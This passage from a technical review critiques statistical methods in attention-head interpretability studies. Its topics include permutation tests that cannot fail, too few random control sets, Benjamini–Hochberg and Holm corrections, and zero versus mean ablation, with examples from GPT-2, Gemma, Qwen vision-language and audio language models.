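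Kendiukhov ran 200 rewirings for each kind of score. The AUROCs in the main text, 0.76 for the real network and 0.69 for the rewired ones, are for correlation scores on a dataset that the supplement describes as brain tissue in one place and immune tissue in another. For attention in K562, the figures are 0.66 and 0.63. Hubs therefore account for about 0.13 of the 0.16 by which attention exceeds chance, or four-fifths. The remaining 0.03 is small and only just significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.046.

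### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they recover known regulatory links, switched some off and repeated the prediction test. Switching off the top 50 lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads most aligned with known regulation matter less than random ones.

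That conclusion is doubtful because removing 50 random heads lowered the AUROC by only 0.0002. The effect seems to depend on which heads the draw includes.

The order of the layers may explain the pattern. The starting value of 0.704 matches the AUROC of layer 13, which suggests that the test uses attention from that layer. If so, switching off heads in layer 13 or later cannot change the result, because those heads act after the model has computed the attention weights that the test uses. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly the same. Attention also matches known links best in the later layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to have any effect, while a random set includes more early ones.

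Kendiukhov switched off attention heads in scGPT and measured the recovery of known links. Removing the top 20 heads did less damage than removing 20 random ones in immune and kidney tissue, but more in brain tissue. All three differences were within the variation between random sets.

### The 95 tests

The evaluation lists 153 results, 95 of which have p-values. Kendiukhov applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all 95 together, and 63 were significant. As a check, Kendiukhov kept only the main test from each analysis, and 19 of those 27 tests were significant.

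The corrected p-values in the supplement cannot all come from one family of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure never reverses the order of p-values within a family, but here 0.002 becomes 0.011 while 0.005 becomes 0.007. Most of the main comparisons have p-values too small for this to matter. Attention's narrow advantage over the rewired networks is more sensitive to the correction, with an original p-value of 0.023. It still passes if all 95 p-values are corrected together, because that requires at least 44 of them to be that small and the supplement lists more than 50.

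Kendiukhov lists the finding that attention has no incremental value as a descriptive result with a confidence interval, not as one of the 95 tests. The interval is better evidence of no gain than a large p-value would be. In T cells, for example, the difference between attention and correlation was not significant, but the test covered only seven experimental changes and could easily have missed a real difference.

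## Repeated words and image regions: testing heads that were picked for their high scores

Kendiukhov's switching-off experiments started with high-scoring heads, as most research on individual heads does. This affects what later tests can show, because heads picked for high scores will beat almost any random group on those same scores, even if the scores are pure noise.

### Heads that respond to repeated words

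In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a word has already appeared in the text. The test used 100 sets of three sentences. In each set, one sentence uses a word such as "doctor" twice, another replaces the second "doctor" with a synonym such as "physician", and the third repeats no content words.

A head's selectivity is its average attention weight from a repeated word back to the first occurrence, divided by its average weight from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. Balogh looked for heads with a selectivity above 3 and an average weight above 0.05 on the first occurrence. They also had to miss fewer than 10% of repeats, where a miss is a weight below 0.01. Four of the 144 heads qualified. (L0H1 is head 1 in layer 0, counting both from zero.)

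| Head | Weight on first occurrence | Weight on random earlier position | Selectivity | Selectivity in Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 146 | 49.3 |
| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 74 | 53.8 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 53 | 22.6 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 0.005 | 51 | 15.4 |

Balogh tested each head with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks two groups of values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Weights on repeated words ranked above weights on unrepeated words and on synonyms. Balogh also used a binomial test to check that the true miss rate was below 5%. All four heads passed at the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/144, or 0.00035. This cut-off corrects for testing all 144 heads, so it also accounts for choosing the best four.

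The Bonferroni correction does not account for dependence within sentences. The 100 sentences contain 238 repeats, and three of the heads missed none of them. If the repeats are independent and the true miss rate is 5%, the probability of no misses is $0.95^{238}$, or about 0.000005. If each sentence counts as only one observation, the probability is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, which is above the cut-off. A larger sample removes this doubt, because no candidate missed more than 0.8% of the 35,998 repeats in 761 passages of Wikipedia text.

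### A permutation test that cannot fail

Balogh also tested the four candidates as a group by comparing them with 10,000 random groups of four heads. None of the random groups had an average selectivity of 79 or more, roughly the candidates' average, and Balogh reports a p-value below 0.0001.

The selection guarantees this result. The candidates have the four highest selectivities, so no other group of four can match their average. The number of possible groups is

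$$\binom{144}{4}=17{,}178{,}876,$$

and the chance that 10,000 random draws include the one winning group is about 0.06%. In all other cases the count is zero. The same would happen with 144 random numbers if a researcher picked the four largest and compared them with random groups of four.

A second p-value has the same problem. Balogh compares the candidates' ranks with those of the other 140 heads and reports p < 10⁻⁷. The four highest-scoring heads out of any 144 would give an exact p-value of 1/17,178,876, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, whatever their scores are.

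The size of the gap is better evidence. The fifth-highest selectivity is only 2.7, and the candidates differ from the other heads by 12.5 standard deviations on average. If the scores were normally distributed noise, the top four of 144 heads would differ from the rest by about 2.4 standard deviations.

A permutation test that the heads could fail would shuffle which words count as repeated, rescore all 144 heads and pick a new top four each time. Selection would then raise the shuffled scores as much as it raises the real ones. This is the maxT method described for amino acids, but with the average of the top four scores instead of the single highest score.

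### New data and a better control

The Wikipedia passages are also a fair test of the selection, because Balogh had already chosen the heads using other sentences. The four candidate heads had an average selectivity of 35 on these passages, compared with 0.6 for other heads in the same layers.

Heads picked for their high scores usually score lower on new data, because some of those scores were high by luck. Luck explains little of the drop here, since L0H1's selectivity on Wikipedia was 49, well below its earlier 95% confidence interval of 105 to 201. Balogh attributes the drop to words such as "the", which recur constantly in ordinary text.

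L3H0 also passed the test on new data, but it turned out to be a different kind of head. Testing on new data can rule out a lucky score, but it can't correct a mistake about what the score measures. Balogh found the mistake while testing how many different words each head could keep track of. A new word counted as a false alarm if its attention to the earlier text exceeded 0.1. L3H0's false alarms rose with the number of different words, closely following the formula for a Bloom filter, a compact memory that makes more false matches as it fills up. However, texts with more different words were also longer.

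In the follow-up, every text had 200 tokens and only the number of different words changed.

| Different words | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 and the ordinary heads gave a false alarm every time, even with five different words. L3H0 attends to earlier text whether or not the current word has appeared before, so Balogh reclassified it, which left three heads.

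L3H0 may still favour repeated words when there are any. Its selectivity was 51, while a head that spread its attention evenly over earlier text would have a selectivity of about 1. Its attention also fell by about half when a very similar word replaced the repeat. Balogh suggests that L3H0 combines broad attention to earlier text with some sensitivity to which word is repeated.

The evidence that L1H11 works like a Bloom filter is weaker than it looks. Balogh reports that the formula fits with an R² of 1.0, but it has two adjustable parameters and only two of the five measurements are below 100%, so a close fit was almost certain. With 50 or more different words, L1H11 gives as many false alarms as an ordinary head.

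### Repeating the search on shuffled data

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, used a permutation test that repeats part of the search. Bektursun scored 192 heads in six layers of the language model Gemma 4 31B by how strongly each head attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. In a separate experiment, Bektursun attached a small trained interface to the same layers, taught the combination to do tasks such as copying and adding bit strings, and disabled the heads one at a time.

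Four of the heads that mattered most for the bit tasks were also among the top 38 for matching words. For four heads drawn at random, the probability of this is

$$\binom{38}{4}\Big/\binom{192}{4}\approx 0.0013.$$

However, Bektursun scored each head's attention in eight ways and could have set the cut-off at the top 30 or the top 50 instead. To account for much of this choice, the permutation test shuffles the scores among the heads 10,000 times and searches the three main scores and all three cut-offs each time. This raises the p-value from 0.0013 to 0.0133.

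A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. The probability that four random heads all land in the top 50 on a given score is 0.0042, so the probability that this happens on at least one of three independent scores is about 0.0125.

The test accounts for neither the other five scores nor the way the heads were chosen. Five heads ranked first or second on at least one bit task, but the permutation test drops the fifth, which ranked 114th for matching words. This means the selection used the same score that the test then shuffles. Bektursun also reports a probability of 0.006 that at least four of five random heads reach the top 38. Widening the cutoff to the top 50 raises this to 0.017, and also allowing for three independent scores raises it to about 0.05. The p-value would be somewhat lower if the scores were correlated, but still much closer to the usual limit than 0.0013 is.

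### Control heads matched by layer and attention

An overlap between two rankings can show that some heads are unusual. To test whether a model depends on those heads, researchers disable them and compare the drop in performance with the drop from disabling other heads. The result therefore depends partly on which other heads they choose.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Researchers usually look for important heads in these models by measuring attention to the image region that a question refers to. Kadir and Sonntag varied this search by using two kinds of question, two collections of images and three sources of attention: the question's tokens, the generated answer's tokens, or only the last token of the prompt. Each of the 12 combinations gave a set of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B,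 about 9% of the model's heads.

They then blocked each set's attention to the image on 400 multiple-choice questions, using photographs from a different collection. The necessity score is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct answer, minus the drop when the photograph does not show that answer.

For every set, they drew 20 random control sets with the same number of heads in each layer. They also drew 20 stricter control sets, replacing each head with one from the same layer that had a similar amount of attention to images in general. This attention match was approximate because some layers didn't have enough similar heads.

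| Source of attention | Necessity scores of the four sets | Sets that beat all 20 layer-matched controls | Sets that beat all 20 stricter controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens | 0.036 to 0.126 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer tokens | 0.010 to 0.038 | 3 | 4 |
| Last prompt token | −0.009 to 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The four sets chosen from last-token attention did no better than their controls, although their heads attend to images as much as the others do. This seems to be because the model takes in the relevant image content while it processes the question, before it reaches the last token. In another experiment, using the sets chosen from question tokens, blocking the image only from the last token had no effect, while blocking it only from the question and answer options had the full effect.

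Attention to the image is a poor guide to which heads are necessary. The 100 heads with the most image attention overall had a necessity score of −0.002. Last-token sets do not always fail, however. In Qwen3.5-9B, one scored 0.223, compared with 0.060 for its single control.

### Why 20 control sets are too few

With 20 random controls, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which passes a single test at the 5% level. But Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 head sets and applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042. No set can reach that with 20 controls, however large its effect. The smallest sufficient number is 239, since

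$$\frac{1}{239+1}=\frac{0.05}{12}.$$

Kadir and Sonntag reran the two strongest sets with 250 controls each. Both sets scored higher than every control, which gives a p-value of 1/251, or 0.0040, and a corrected value of 0.048. Their scores were 17 and 19 standard deviations above the control average. Kadir and Sonntag picked these two sets after seeing their high scores, but the correction over all 12 sets accounts for that choice. Five other sets also scored higher than all 20 of their layer-matched controls, but 20 draws are too few to pass the correction, however strong the effect.

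With more controls, a negligible effect can also be significant. In a further test, Kadir and Sonntag used 100 controls per set and a score with a maximum of 0.716. Two last-token sets scored only 0.004 and 0.001 but still beat every control, because all the controls scored extremely close to zero.

### One control can give either answer

The scores of control sets can also vary widely. Kadir and Sonntag forced each set of heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how the answer changed. A set's score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to that answer's region, minus the probability when they attend to a wrong region. Layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets stood out from its controls. Two earlier studies of visual heads had each compared against a single random set.

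Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, found the same problem in audio language models. The models are given a recording of six people speaking in turn and then describe what one of them talks about. Das forced selected heads to attend to one speaker and counted how often the description matched that speaker. In Ultravox, forcing one group of 29 heads produced a match 38% of the time. Five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer ranged from 1% to 65%, so a comparison with only one random group could have made the selected heads look much better or much worse than chance.

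In another model, Qwen2-Audio, five groups of 34 heads all scored between 13% and 16%. Researchers cannot know in advance whether groups will score this similarly, so they need to draw several control groups. Testing one control group on more recordings would not help, because the variation comes from which heads are in the group.

Layer-matched random sets also have to match the layers of the heads being tested. Das found that the 100 Ultravox heads with the most attention on the requested speaker directed the description correctly on only 1.7% of trials. These heads are in layer 6 on average, while the random comparison sets of 100 heads are in layer 23 on average, so the low score could be due to the selection method or to depth.

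Control heads can be matched to the chosen heads by depth, but Das points out that they can't be matched by selection score. If the chosen heads are the 100 with the highest scores, every remaining head has a lower score.

Other differences between heads can matter as much as depth. Bektursun connected one Gemma layer to a simulated robot task and disabled L26.28, one of the four heads from the overlap test. The success rate fell from 63% to 10%, a drop of 53 percentage points. Disabling a head in the same layer with a low word-matching score lowered the rate only to 47%, so L26.28's effect was 3.2 times as large. But the average drop for three heads with similarly large output weights was 46 points, which reduces the ratio to 1.2.

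### What ablation adds to an alignment score

Alignment scores are "purely associative", as Vig and colleagues said of their own analysis, and the rest of the network may not use a head's output. Ablation, which means disabling a head or replacing its output, tests whether the model relies on that head. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two heads in the same layer of a model for tabular data. They concentrate their attention equally strongly, but ablating one has a large effect and ablating the other has almost none.

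*ObserverBench* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence without testing heads on the data used to select them. It ranks 784 heads by attention, then ablates the top 32 on separate data to choose eight. On 256 new prompts, ablating those eight did much more damage than ablating matched heads from the same layers.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used a similar split on GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a repeated list of four words. Huang chose the five heads with the largest ablation effects on 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of the five lowered the log probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. None of the 1,000 random sets or 1,000 layer-matched sets had an effect that large.

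The heads matter for this task but may not be specific to it. Removing them also lowered the log probability of correct answers to arithmetic problems by about 0.27. The difference between the tasks had a p-value of 0.078, which rose to 0.274 in a larger repeat with 500 examples.

Huang's five heads include none of the three repeated-word heads that Balogh identified, even though the task depends on a repetition and both studies used the same model. As with contact heads, the heads with the clearest alignment are not always the most important.

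### Where ablation can mislead

Ablation code can fail to remove the head it is meant to remove. Huang found existing code that set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads, which removed a little of every head instead of all of one. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty code had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

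The measure of performance can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic problems correctly, so its accuracy could not fall any further. Huang therefore compared heads using the log probability of the correct answer, which could still fall.

The choice of replacement for the head's output also matters. Suppose one number in a head's output varies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Setting it to zero removes the variation and the constant part that later layers may depend on. Replacing it with 5, which is called mean ablation, removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes mean ablation as often preferable in controlled settings, but reports that practical versions of it distinguished only weakly between groups of heads.

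In Balogh's study, the choice reversed the result. The table shows how ablating the four original candidates changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Method | Sentences with a repeat | Sentences without one |
|---|---|---|
| Set output to zero | +14.3% | −0.3% |
| Replace output with its average | +9.3% | +13.0% |

The heads seem to matter only for repeated words under zero ablation, but under mean ablation they matter slightly more when nothing repeats. Balogh prefers mean ablation and concludes that the heads also have broader uses. Mean ablation needs its own data for calculating the average, so *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses separate sets of prompts to choose the heads, calculate the average and measure the effect.

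A small effect from removing a head does not prove that the head is unimportant, because other heads may compensate for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.60, not far above chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew when the three heads that the backups compensate for were already disabled gave an AUROC of 0.94.

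Ablation effects can also be noisy. Basavaraj and Kumar removed one component of each head's output and measured the effect on two halves of their data. The two sets of results correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M, another small language model. When effects are this unreliable, alignment scores may correlate weakly with them even if the heads that track a property are the ones the model uses.
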